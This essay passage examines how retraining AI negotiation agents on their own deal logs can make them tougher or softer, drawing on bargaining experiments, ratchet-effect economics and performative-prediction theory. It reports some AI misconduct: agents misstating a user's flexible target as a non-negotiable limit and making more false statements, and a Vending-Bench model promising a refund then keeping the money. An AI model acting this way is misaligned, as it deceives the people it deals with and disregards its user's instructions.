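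Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then applied reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models captured, but usually reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but erased nearly all of the gain in surplus share.

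The 14-billion-parameter seller earned less when it became tougher after imitation, and more when it softened again after reinforcement learning. Against GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49% after imitation, then rose to 99% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the surplus in completed deals was 39% before training, no more than 68% in any price bracket after imitation, and 40% after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the share by the deal rate gives roughly what it earned per negotiation: 38% of the surplus before training, at most 34% after imitation, and 40% after reinforcement learning.

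Reinforcement learning left the smaller model worse off as a buyer. Imitation had raised its deal rate from 54% to 70% and its share of the surplus in those deals from 22% to 41%, so it averaged about 29% of the surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, its share fell to 20%, so it would have got less than before even if it had closed every deal.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a price beyond the agent's own limit. The agent therefore had no reason to prefer walking away when no good deal existed. In negotiations with GPT-4.1 where no good deal existed, the smaller model, as a seller, accepted such prices 4% of the time before imitation, 0.5% after it, and 4% again after reinforcement learning.

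This explanation seems incomplete, though. Liu and colleagues' buyer also scored zero for walking away, and it became much tougher. The small buyer's reward for surplus should have favoured the policy it had learned by imitation, but that reward made up at most 1 point of a possible 2.5. The rest depended on writing valid commands and bargaining consistently, for example by not accepting an offer worse than one it had already refused. A quick agreement leaves fewer chances to break such rules, which may have pushed the agent towards closing early. The pilot study had only one training opponent and two sizes of model, so it can't establish the cause.

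### What happened with human partners

*Deal or No Deal?*, published in 2017 by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook, gave an early sign that training on outcomes can make an agent concede less. Its agents bargained in plain English over books, hats and balls. The team first trained an agent to imitate human dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to improve its score against a simulated partner. In an experiment with people, the resulting agent held out for longer and often repeated the same demand in different words.

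Refusing to budge worked well on the simulated partner. Human partners were more likely to walk away, even though they earned nothing without a deal. Apparently many of them preferred that to giving in, much as some participants in Osaka lost points by rejecting offers of 40 points. An agent that trains only against a partner without this sort of pride will overestimate how far it can push people.

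A large competition organised by MIT researchers provides evidence for a gentler approach (Vaccaro et al., 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better on the main measures of success, including reaching a deal. Expressing gratitude and asking the other side questions were also associated with better results. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but dominance was associated with longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

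This is good evidence against the idea that an agent must be unpleasant to succeed. It is weaker evidence against hardening, because an agent can be warm and still refuse to lower its price. In Hua and colleagues' camping game, reinforcement learning raised the share of polite messages from 16% to 59% and the share with firm language from 1% to 11%. The agent also made excessive concessions less often. A customer may not notice that such an agent has hardened, and a firm that judges its agent by tone may miss it too.

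The competition also compared different instructions, not the same agent before and after training. Some of the warm agents' advantage may come from other things good negotiators put in their instructions. Both sides were AI agents, so the results don't show whether people would reward warmth with better offers.

### Toughness without training

An agent can also become tougher without training. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight models in seven bargaining games, with 11,200 runs in total. In some runs, the agent bargained alone from a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close a deal. Another language model played the user.

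With a user present, agents opened 0.30 standard deviations more aggressively and made concessions 0.37 standard deviations smaller. They spread these concessions over about five offers instead of three. The side with the user earned 13.7% more on average. The effects differed between games, and in the camping game concessions became larger.

Agents with a user also presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit more often, in 17% of runs compared with 3% when the agent bargained alone. In one case the user described a price as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. Misstating limits in this way had hardly any relation to how much the agent earned.

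The gain in earnings depended on what the user said. It disappeared when the user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user gave real guidance at the start and then only such replies. But misleading or false statements to the other side were roughly twice as common with an active user and still somewhat more common with a passive one.

This makes the third premise harder to test at a real firm. Suppose the mattress shop retrains its agent and, in the same week, starts asking a manager to approve large discounts. The agent may open higher and concede more slowly because of the new approval step alone. To find out what retraining did, the shop would have to test the old and retrained agents with the same manager, or both without one.

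Instructions can matter just as much. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business, a model deals with customers and suppliers by email and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (February 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Claudius, the office shopkeeper in Project Vend, had usually erred by being too generous. Openly refusing the refund would have been tougher than Claudius's usual treatment of customers, but promising it and keeping the money was deceptive. A shop that measured only its agent's payouts would record both the same way.

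### What decides the direction

The reward matters most, particularly how it scores an impasse. For example, if a soft policy closes 90% of deals and gets 40% of the surplus in each, it earns an average of 0.36 of the surplus per negotiation. If a firm policy closes 60% and gets 70%, it earns 0.42, so a reward based on profit alone favours the firm policy. If the reward also subtracts a penalty *k* for every impasse, the soft policy scores 0.36 − 0.1*k* and the firm one 0.42 − 0.4*k*, so the soft policy scores higher when *k* is above 0.2.

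A penalty worth a fifth of the surplus is therefore enough to reverse the direction of training in this example. Such a penalty can also serve the seller's own interests. A shopper who buys a mattress might come back for a bed frame, so a reward that ignores future sales understates the cost of an impasse. By contrast, the penalty used for CHAI, the haggling agent described earlier, was too large.

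The effect of training also depends on how tough the agent is at the start. Before training, Liu and colleagues' buyer opened close to its limit, so it had a lot of room to become tougher. Bergemann and colleagues' larger seller had already become too tough through imitation, and reinforcement learning made it softer. If an agent gives discounts to anyone who repeats a bid, training on profit should make it tougher.

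All of the 2026 reinforcement learning experiments in this section let the agent try new offers and see how the other side reacted. A firm that trains only on its deal log can't do that, and a log of only closed deals can mislead the agent into conceding too much or too little. The experiments therefore show what an agent may learn when it can test how tough to be, which is probably more favourable than learning from old conversations.

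The choice of training partner can also make toughness look safer than it is. The buyer's deal rate fell from 92% against the seller it had trained with to 75% against GPT-5.4, and neither seller could get offended and take its business elsewhere for good, as real customers can. Nearly all the evidence on hardening comes from simulated counterparts. In the main exception, the 2017 experiment, people walked out more often than training had prepared the agent for. Training on real customers would at least capture such walkouts, provided the firm kept the data from its failed negotiations.

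The third premise, that honest customers get worse terms because of what exploiters did, is more specific, and none of these experiments tested it. To test it, a researcher could train two copies of the same agent, one on a log that included exploiters and the other on a log without them, then give both the same script of honest bids. If the first copy conceded less, the difference would be how much the exploiters had worsened terms for honest customers.

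Without such a comparison, a firm could easily blame the wrong people. The sellers in Liu and colleagues' first experiment hadn't exploited anyone, and the buyer agent still learned to open at $10 for a $70 cologne. An agent that becomes tougher after retraining may only have learned to stop giving too much away to ordinary customers.

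## How people adapt to a tougher agent and to one that learns

Customers can respond in several ways to an agent that has become tougher, whatever the cause. According to the fourth premise, they use tactics that call for still more firmness, but other responses are possible and leave different traces in the next deal log. Suppose the shop with the £100 item that costs it £60 has a retrained agent that now holds its price against every threat to leave.

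A buyer can give in and pay £100. The log then records that holding the price earned £40, so nothing in that deal trains the agent to undo the change, and the shop has nothing new to defend against. A buyer can leave, and if the shop keeps its failed deals, each departure counts against holding the price and may make the next version softer. A buyer can also push harder, perhaps by opening at £40 and threatening to leave three times instead of once, or change tactic and forge a quote from a rival.

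Only pushing harder and changing tactic keep the cycle of exploitation and retraining going, and only if they sometimes work, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. If forged quotes bring the price down to £80, for example, the log contains new losses, and the next version of the agent may learn to ignore quotes, including real ones.

There is some evidence that people give in or leave. In Osaka, most players accepted the AI's offer of 40 points, while in Facebook's 2017 experiment many people walked out on an agent that kept repeating its demand. The staff in Project Vend changed tactics, but mostly for fun. The evidence about people with something to gain is less direct.

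### Tough agents and the willingness to deceive

Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World*, had 225 online workers negotiate with one of four agents over how to divide 20 items in ten minutes. Two of the agents were tough. They opened by demanding nearly everything and gave ground only gradually, as the person kept trying. The other two made fair offers throughout. One agent of each kind was polite and the other was rude. (If someone typed that its offer sucked, the rude fair agent replied, "Well, so does your face!")

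The tough agents earned 36.6 points on average and the fair ones 32.1. People earned 24.7 points against a tough agent and 30.1 against a fair one. The combined total was almost the same, at about 61 points with a tough agent and 62 with a fair one, so toughness mostly moved points from the person to the agent. Rudeness made no significant difference to either side's score. These results would give a firm little reason to soften its agent, since many people gave up points to the tough ones instead of walking away.

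But people who had faced a tough agent became more willing to authorise deceptive tactics. Before and after the negotiation, participants imagined they had bought an agent to negotiate for them and rated how willing they would be to authorise each of 17 tactics. None of the four agents had lied or hidden its preferences, so people weren't copying what they had seen.

The deception score covers outright misrepresentation, but also withholding information and showing anger or disappointment to get concessions. One of its items is hiding one's real bottom line, which most hagglers do.

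Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, report three studies. People with more negotiating experience endorsed deception more readily, and so did people whose past experience had been bad, after the researchers controlled for the amount of experience. In the last study, participants chose how ethically an agent would behave when negotiating for real money on their behalf. They first negotiated once with what they believed was another person's agent, and could then change their settings. After facing a tough negotiator, they were much more willing to tell their own agent to lie and to manipulate emotions. This design is so similar to the 2018 one that the two papers may describe the same experiment, so it is safer not to count them as separate evidence.

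Mell and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. A bad negotiation might introduce people to tactics they didn't know, make them want to retaliate, or leave them with a gloomier view of how negotiation works. Retaliation would fall on the shop whose agent had been tough, whereas a gloomier view could change how the customer negotiates with every other seller, including those that had never made their agents tougher.

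This is the best support for one part of the fourth premise, that people who used to bargain plainly take up tricks. Its main weakness is that the participants only said what they would authorise, and the researchers didn't observe them lying to a tough agent. Letting software lie may also be easier than typing the lie yourself. In the first of the three 2020 studies, inexperienced negotiators were more comfortable with deception when an agent would do it for them. Mell and colleagues point out that earlier work by de Melo and others found the opposite tendency, with people treating each other more fairly when they acted through agents.

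### Refusing offers in order to train an AI

Customers who know that an agent learns can also turn down a poor offer to influence what its next version will offer. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on this with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI to propose splits rejected more unfair offers than the other participants did, and lost money by doing so.

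The method comes from an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). In its first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half the proposals supposedly came from other people and half from an AI, and each offered the participant between $1 and $6. The researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. 110 participants read that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. They rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did, but no more of the fair ones. Whether an offer supposedly came from a human or an AI made no reliable difference.

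The 2023 paper plots the acceptance rates without listing them, but its test statistics indicate roughly how large the effect was. In the first experiment, the groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by a little over a third of a standard deviation. In the second, the difference was nearly twice that.

The second experiment added a group who read that only other people would meet the AI they were training. They rejected about as many unfair offers as those who expected to meet it themselves. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the effect also persisted when participants learned that nobody in the study would face the AI. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that it persisted when the researchers removed the webcam icon, too. So being watched by an icon doesn't explain the effect.

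Participants in the 2024 paper also kept the habit. When they came back two or three days later, as GovTech reports, the researchers told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. If shoppers formed habits in the same way, an agent might still face resistance that its predecessor had caused.

This behaviour is an attempt to teach the agent, which is different from exploiting it. The participants did not use a weakness in the proposer to win a concession. They gave up money by rejecting low offers, as people also do with human proposers. Shoppers who haggle often bluff by turning down a price they would gladly pay.

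This kind of teaching also pushes training in the opposite direction from the fourth premise. If stingy offers fail more often, a shop that keeps failed deals in its training data has a reason to make better offers. If the shop drops those deals, the agent never learns from the refusals, even though shoppers gave up deals to teach it.

It isn't clear that the participants were trying to teach anything. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told Washington University that they may have just followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. Rejecting an offer also cost them very little. In the 2023 experiments, participants received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers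 when the stakes are higher.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested whether people teach strategically. Participants' responses to offers trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a follow-up session, including, for some participants, their own. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants more immediately and trained the AI to accept unfair offers later, but participants rejected them anyway. People may therefore teach an agent what feels fair even when teaching it something else would earn them more.

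Most customers may not change their behaviour. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let participants choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read how. Most agreed, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have been more inclined to reject unfair offers. Either way, a shop that mentions retraining in its privacy notice shouldn't expect many customers to bargain differently.

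None of the participants in the 2023 experiments knew how the AI would learn from them. Treiman and colleagues predicted that people would punish low offers more if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own rewards. Such an AI would be closer to a shop's agent, which learns to earn money for the shop.

### An agent that adapts to each person

An agent can also adapt within a conversation, as a robot did in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 66 students at a Turkish university negotiated with a small humanoid robot over a shared holiday. They had ten minutes to agree on where to go, where to stay, when to travel and what to do, and both sides scored zero if they reached no deal.

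The robot watched each student's face and estimated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. It tended to hold its position if the estimates rose and concede if they fell. Every student negotiated twice. In one session, the robot used a fixed model to make the estimates. In the other, it used a model that had trained on that student's face during a six-minute practice negotiation and kept updating. The robot used the same rule to turn the estimates into offers in both sessions.

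Students conceded in 28.1% of their moves with the fixed model and 37.4% with the adaptive one. A move counted as a concession if it was worse for the student and better for the robot than the student's previous offer, however small the change. The robot's average result rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students' average went from 0.76 to 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

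Keskin and colleagues caution that the students may have made the extra concessions because they were persuaded or because they adjusted to the robot's bargaining stance. Neither explanation can be distinguished from cooperation by the concession rate alone. The analysis also didn't show that the extra concessions produced the robot's extra gain. The robot conceded equally often in both conditions, so it wasn't obviously tougher. The team didn't check whether the adaptive model read faces more accurately.

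The order of the sessions complicates the result further. Students who met the fixed version first conceded in 34.5% of their moves, then in 36.0% with the adaptive version. Those who met the adaptive version first conceded in 38.8%, then in only 22.1% with the fixed one. Most of the average gap therefore comes from the second group's drop. These students may have bargained harder because their first opponent had drawn concessions from them, which would be a small example of the fourth premise, or they may just have found the fixed version easier to resist. Keskin and colleagues say they can't rule out carry-over between sessions, and the difference in first sessions alone is too imprecise to settle the matter.

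The robot learned to read faces but never retrained its bargaining policy on the results of its deals. At most, the experiment shows that people may give a little more to an agent that adapts to them. It doesn't show how they would respond if they knew about the adaptation and expected to meet the robot every month.

### When refusing a deal pays

Someone who does expect to come back can work out whether a lesson is worth its cost. Suppose a buyer could make a deal worth £10 to them today. If they refuse, the agent will learn to charge them £3 less in each of their next five deals. Future savings count for less than present ones, so the buyer multiplies them by a discount factor of 0.9 for each deal they have to wait. The savings are worth

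£3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ £11.06

The refusal costs £10, so it pays, but by only £1.06. The buyer would have to be more than 90% sure that the agent would learn the lesson. Small changes to the example also reverse the answer:

| Buyer's situation | Value of later savings | Does refusing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Five later deals | £11.06 | Yes |
| Four later deals | £9.29 | No |
| Five later deals, but the price falls only from the third | £5.93 | No |
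| Five later deals, with the buyer's influence cut to a thousandth | £0.01 | No |
| No later deals | £0 | No |
| Deals that continue indefinitely | £27.00 | Yes |

The delay in the third row could easily occur if a shop retrains its agent only every few months. The fourth row assumes that the shop trains one agent on everybody's deals, so one refusal among a thousand customers lowers the price by a thousandth of £3. If all thousand refused, the price would fall by the full £3 and each customer would be better off. But each would do even better by taking today's £10 while the others refused.

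Teaching by refusal is therefore mainly an option for large repeat customers and suppliers, and even they need a lot of influence over what the agent learns. Walmart's chatbot started with suppliers too small to be worth a human buyer's time, who are the least able to change a policy trained on everyone's deals. Small suppliers have more influence if the agent keeps separate records for each supplier, as Maersk's may do, because other suppliers' deals then don't weaken the effect of their refusals.

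Economists have studied this incentive for decades as the ratchet effect. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed a planner who sets a firm's targets based on its past performance. A firm that does well this year gets a harder target next year, so a productive firm has a reason to hold back.

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, applied similar reasoning to a seller and a buyer who deal with each other repeatedly. For example, a company might rent out a machine by the month to a customer who values it at either £100 or £60 a month, without knowing which. It plans to ask a high price in the first month, then charge £100 a month if the customer accepts and £60 if the customer refuses.

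A £100 customer who refuses gives up the first month but saves £40 in every later one. If there is one later month, the saving is worth £36 today, so the customer will accept a first price of at most £64. If there are two, the saving is worth £68.40, and the customer will accept at most £31.60. A £60 customer would also accept that price, so the seller would learn nothing from an acceptance. Hart and Tirole show that when the relationship is long and the customer patient, the seller does best to charge the low price until near the end.

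The company's ability to learn can therefore cost it money. If there is more than a 60% chance that the customer is the £100 kind, the company would expect to earn more by committing to charge £100 every month, whatever the customer did. In this model, when the company responds more toughly to what it learns, customers reveal less and the price ends up low. Patient customers could also win just by saying no, without the escalation that the fourth premise predicts.

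Computer scientists later studied how well a pricing algorithm can do against such a customer. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) considered a seller that offers the same buyer a price in each round and learns from the responses. They measured how much revenue the seller loses compared with selling to a truthful buyer, who accepts any price below their real value. Some algorithms can make the average loss per round shrink towards zero if the buyer cares less about later savings than present ones. When the buyer values both equally, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever algorithm the seller uses.

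A standard guarantee for learning algorithms doesn't remove the problem. A "no-regret" learner does almost as well, on average over many rounds, as if it had always chosen the best single action. But the opponent's moves determine which action looks best. If a customer values the £100 item at its full price but refuses to pay more than £65, the shop's agent earns £5 at £65 and nothing at higher prices. It will settle near £65 and have no regret, because no other fixed price would have earned more from a customer who refuses in this way.

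Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove a general version of this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can get at least about as much as they would by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner make its best reply. Many learners favour whichever action has the best average record so far, and in some games a player can do even better against them by building up a misleading record and then changing strategy. This extra gain disappears if the learner meets a stronger guarantee, that it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. The customer who holds out for £65 would still succeed against a learner with this guarantee.

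### Crowds, shared tips and customers' own agents

These models mostly have one customer facing one learner. A shop has thousands of customers, most of whom may never return, so their incentives are different. Teaching an agent to be generous costs a customer money and mainly benefits other people. Bluffing pays immediately, and if it makes the agent tougher, everyone who comes later gets a worse deal.

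At the £100 shop, a buyer who bluffs saves £20 if the agent concedes. If 30% of threats are bluffs, the shop should keep conceding. If word spreads and the share rises to 60%, holding the price earns £24 per threat and conceding only £20, so an agent trained on a complete log should learn to hold. The 40% of buyers whose threats are real then leave without the item. Bluffing was sensible for each buyer who did it, and none had reason to consider the next version of the agent, so a crowd of strangers is more likely to train an agent to be firm than generous.

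For the cycle to continue, shoppers then need a new trick. Most won't look for one themselves, so they would have to get it from somebody else. The clearest recorded trade in such methods is still the sale of refund-abuse methods on Xianyu. There is less evidence for bargaining agents. George McGowan only predicted that shoppers would share guides, and the staff in Project Vend shared discount codes. Neither case shows shoppers sharing one new method after another as a shop retrains its agent.

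Sharing a trick can also make it stop working sooner, because a thousand copies of the same message are easy to notice in the log. One careful shopper who uses it to save £10 a month may go unnoticed for years. People who profit from a weakness therefore have a reason to keep it to themselves, unless they earn more by selling the method.

People sometimes work together to train a machine even when they have no financial motive. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay learned quickly and in public, so users could see their efforts working. A shopper who tries to influence a pricing policy may wait months and never learn whether the attempt had any effect.

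Customers' own AI agents could change these incentives. Thousands of Xianyu sellers have already tried FishBargain, an agent that bargains for the seller. An agent working for buyers could search for weaknesses with far less effort than a person. If the shop let it keep starting new chats, it could try every possible opening offer many times, as Fu and colleagues did when they tested GPT-5.4. If one company's assistant bargained for many shoppers, it could also reuse whatever worked, without anyone posting a guide.

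Such an assistant would be a repeat customer even if each of its users bought only once. It could refuse deals today to lower prices for its users later, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that this would rarely pay. If its influence on the price is proportional to its share of the shop's deals, it would need to handle more than 90% of them to recover the £10 it gave up on each refusal over five later rounds. Even if the deals continued indefinitely, it would need about 37%. Its users would also have to accept losing a good deal so that other people could get lower prices later.

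Lying on a user's behalf wouldn't require any such sacrifice. According to Young's report on the 2020 paper by Mell and colleagues, the researchers thought bots should become more deceptive when a negotiation turns tough, because their users would want them to. A shop that made its agent tougher might then face more invented quotes and false limits, which would give it a reason to make the agent tougher again. Users' agents could do some of this without being told to lie, since the agents that Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested sometimes presented a user's flexible wish as a fixed limit.

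## Whether repeated retraining settles down

If shoppers respond to a tougher agent with new tricks and the shop trains on those chats too, the agent might become tougher still, level off, or swing between tough and soft. The fifth premise is that this process ends with a worse result than it had to. To test this, we need to work out where repeated retraining leads and compare that with what another policy would have achieved.

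### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction is the theory of models that change the data they later train on. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Firms usually respond to such shifts by retraining on newer data, and the team worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

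In their notation, *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a firm deploys a model with parameters θ. For a bargaining agent, this would be the kind of deal log that the agent brings about. A loss function measures how badly a model does on each piece of data. Every retraining then picks the model that would have done best on the data from the previous one:

θₙ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θₙ)

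A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces. A firm can test whether its current model is stable by checking whether another model would have done better on the current log. It can't find the optimum that way, because it has no logs from agents it has never deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

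ε < γ / β

Here ε is people's sensitivity, the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss's strong convexity, γ, is its minimum upward curvature as the model moves away from its best setting. The loss's smoothness, β, is the most its slope can change when the data shifts by one unit.

A one-unit change in the model shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given change in slope moves its lowest point, so the next retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ units. If εβ/γ is below 1, as the condition requires, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the changes shrink towards zero. If people are more sensitive than the condition allows, retraining may never converge.

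### A model of firmness

Suppose a shop can set its agent's firmness, *t*, anywhere from 0 to 24. Shoppers push for a lower price with an intensity *z*, which covers bluffs, repeated bids and invented quotes alike. It depends on the agent:

*z* = 10 + *bt*, but never below zero

If *b* is positive, people push harder against a firmer agent. If *b* is negative, they tend to give up. The seller's loss is

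*t*²/2 + *z*(24 − *t*)

The first part is the cost of deals the agent loses by being firm, which grows faster as firmness rises. The second part is what people extract by pushing, which falls to zero at a firmness of 24. These numbers are invented for illustration. The invented shop keeps its failed deals in the log and counts its losses correctly, so any trouble comes from the retraining cycle and not from faulty records.

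Retraining treats *z*, how hard people push, as fixed, because the log records only how hard they pushed against the last agent. Raising firmness *t* slightly then loses *t* per unit in missed deals and saves *z* per unit in concessions. These balance when *t* = *z*, so retraining sets the new agent's firmness there. If the first agent has a firmness of 0, people push at 10, and the first retraining raises firmness to 10. With *b* = 0.25, people respond by pushing at 12.5, and the second retraining matches that. The third raises firmness to 13.1, and with further retraining it settles at 13.3.

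To find the performative optimum, the shop would have to replace *z* with 10 + *bt* before choosing *t*. When *b* is 0.25, this gives a firmness of 8 and a loss of 224, compared with 231 at the stable point. The table shows the results for this response and three others.

| *b* | Firmness of successive agents | Where it ends | Seller's loss there | Best fixed firmness | Seller's loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
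| 0.25 | 0, 10, 12.5, 13.1 | 13.3 | 231 | 8 | 224 |
| −0.25 | 0, 10, 7.5, 8.1 | 8 | 160 | 10.7 | 154.7 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 24 | 24, the cap | 288 | 0 | 240 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, 0, 10 | Nowhere | 145 on average | 8.3 | 34.7 |

In this model, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition for convergence is that *b* lies between −1 and 1.

When *b* is 0.25, the agent ends up too firm because retraining doesn't account for the pushing that the agent's firmness provokes. When *b* is −0.25, the agent ends up too soft. Its firmness discourages people from pushing, so the next log contains less pushing, and retraining then makes the agent less firm.

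When *b* is 1.2, each increase in firmness provokes a larger increase in pushing, and the agent's firmness rises until it reaches the cap. At the cap, nobody can extract anything from the agent, but the shop loses more from missed deals than it lost to people who pushed the original soft agent.

When *b* is −1.2, a firm agent makes people stop pushing altogether. The next log then contains no pushing, so retraining on it returns firmness to 0, and people start pushing again. A constant firmness of 8.3 would have been just enough to stop the pushing.

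The fourth premise is that people respond with tactics that call for more firmness, so it covers only positive values of *b*. The fifth can be true even when the fourth is false, because the seller does worse than necessary in all four rows, including the two where people back off.

The stable point is worse for the seller than the seller's optimum, but it isn't always worse for customers. With *b* at 0.25, lost deals cost 89 at the stable point and 32 at the optimum, so the extra firmness is bad for both sides. With *b* at −0.25, lost deals cost 32 at the stable point and 57 at the optimum, so a seller that found its best policy would turn more customers away.

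Repeated retraining can settle on a bad agent. When *b* is 0.6, which satisfies the convergence condition, firmness still rises through 10, 16, 19.6 and 21.8 up to the cap. In this model, whenever *b* is above about 0.3, repeated retraining leaves the seller worse off than keeping the original agent, which has a firmness of 0.

### What the log shows at a stable point

When *b* is 0.25 and firmness has settled at 13.3, the shop's log contains no evidence that a softer agent would do better. The log records only how much people pushed at 13.3, and against that much pushing a firmness of 8 would have cost 245 instead of 231. With a firmness of 8, the cost would really be 224, because people would push less against the softer agent. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what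 we already believe.

A model can do well by learning, which means finding what works best on the data as they are, or by steering, which means changing the data into something easier to deal with. Moving from 13.3 to 8 adds 14 to the seller's loss on the existing data, but steering reduces the loss by 21 because people push less. Ordinary retraining is based only on the increase of 14.

The shop could notice a problem on the way to the stable point by comparing its expected losses with its actual ones. From the first log, it would expect the first retraining to cut its loss from 240 to 190, but people push harder and the loss falls only to 225. It would expect the second retraining to cut the loss to 222, but the loss rises to 229. Further retraining raises it to 231. The shop would have done better to stop after the first retraining, although retraining again seemed justified after each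 new log.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable point and a performative optimum can't be too far apart. The distance is at most

2*L*ε / γ

where *L* is the most that one more unit of pushing can add to the loss. In the firmness model *L* is 24, so with *b* at 0.25 the limit is 12, half the entire scale. The real distance is 5.3. The theorem is reassuring when people hardly react to the agent, but a shop whose customers react noticeably could satisfy it and still have an agent that is much too hard.

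### People who adapt gradually

The theory so far assumes that people respond at once and only to the current model. Shoppers may take weeks to notice that an agent has changed, and some will keep habits they formed with an earlier one. In the experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people who had trained an AI were still rejecting more unfair offers days later. *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (Urmi, 2026) studied six-round chat negotiations in which one side's alternative to a deal changed partway through. Negotiators moved towards more positional tactics, and how they adapted depended on how they had behaved before the change.

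Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for such history. In their version, the new distribution of data depends on the deployed model and also on the previous distribution. If ε limits the effect of each, retraining converges when

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

With β and γ both equal to 1, as in the firmness model, ε must be below 0.5 instead of 1.

An example based on theirs shows why the condition is stricter. Suppose people's pushing is 10, plus 0.6 times their previous pushing, plus 0.6 times the agent's firmness. Each effect looks moderate alone, but the last retraining set the agent's firmness equal to people's previous pushing, so together they add 1.2 times the agent's firmness. Its firmness then climbs to the cap, exactly as it does when *b* is 1.2.

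Gradual adaptation can also help the agent settle. When *b* is −1.2, the agent's firmness swings between 0 and 10. If people move only halfway from their old intensity to the new one each time, firmness runs 0, 10, 5, 4.5 and stays close to 4.5. The agent settles even though this response breaks Brown and colleagues' condition, because that condition has to cover the worst case. The seller's loss is then about 99, which is below the average of 145 during the swings but still far above the best possible loss of 34.7.

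Brown and colleagues also consider groups who learn about changes to the model at different speeds, so each group responds to the version from a different number of rounds ago. Retraining still converges under the original condition, though more slowly. In their simulation of loan applications, three groups began with identical data and could alter some of it to look more creditworthy. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest.

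At a shop, the group slowest to adapt might be people who still bargain plainly while others have read a guide to the agent's weaknesses. They would face an agent trained on tricks they had never heard of. The gap in the loan simulation closed as retraining converged, but at a shop where new tricks keep appearing, they might never catch up.

### Policies for whole conversations

An agent in a real chat has more than one setting to adjust, because it picks a reply at every turn and each reply affects which situations come up later. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to policies for sequential decisions like these. Deploying a policy can change both the reward for each action and the chances of moving from one state to another. At a shop, a new agent might change how much a refusal earns and how often it leads to another bid.

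Their simplest example has a single state with two actions, and we can read it as a bargaining problem. Suppose the agent concedes in a share θ of its chats and holds its price in the rest. Conceding averages 0.5 − 0.2θ and holding averages 0.5 + 0.2θ, perhaps because an occasional concession makes buyers more willing to accept a firm price. An agent that concedes in a quarter of its chats averages 0.45 when it concedes and 0.55 when it holds, which gives 0.525 overall.

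Holding looks better than conceding in the log, so retraining removes the concessions. The goodwill then disappears, and the agent earns 0.5 from every chat. Always holding is stable because nothing in the new log would make conceding look better. This agent has hardened and the shop earns less, although nobody exploited the agent.

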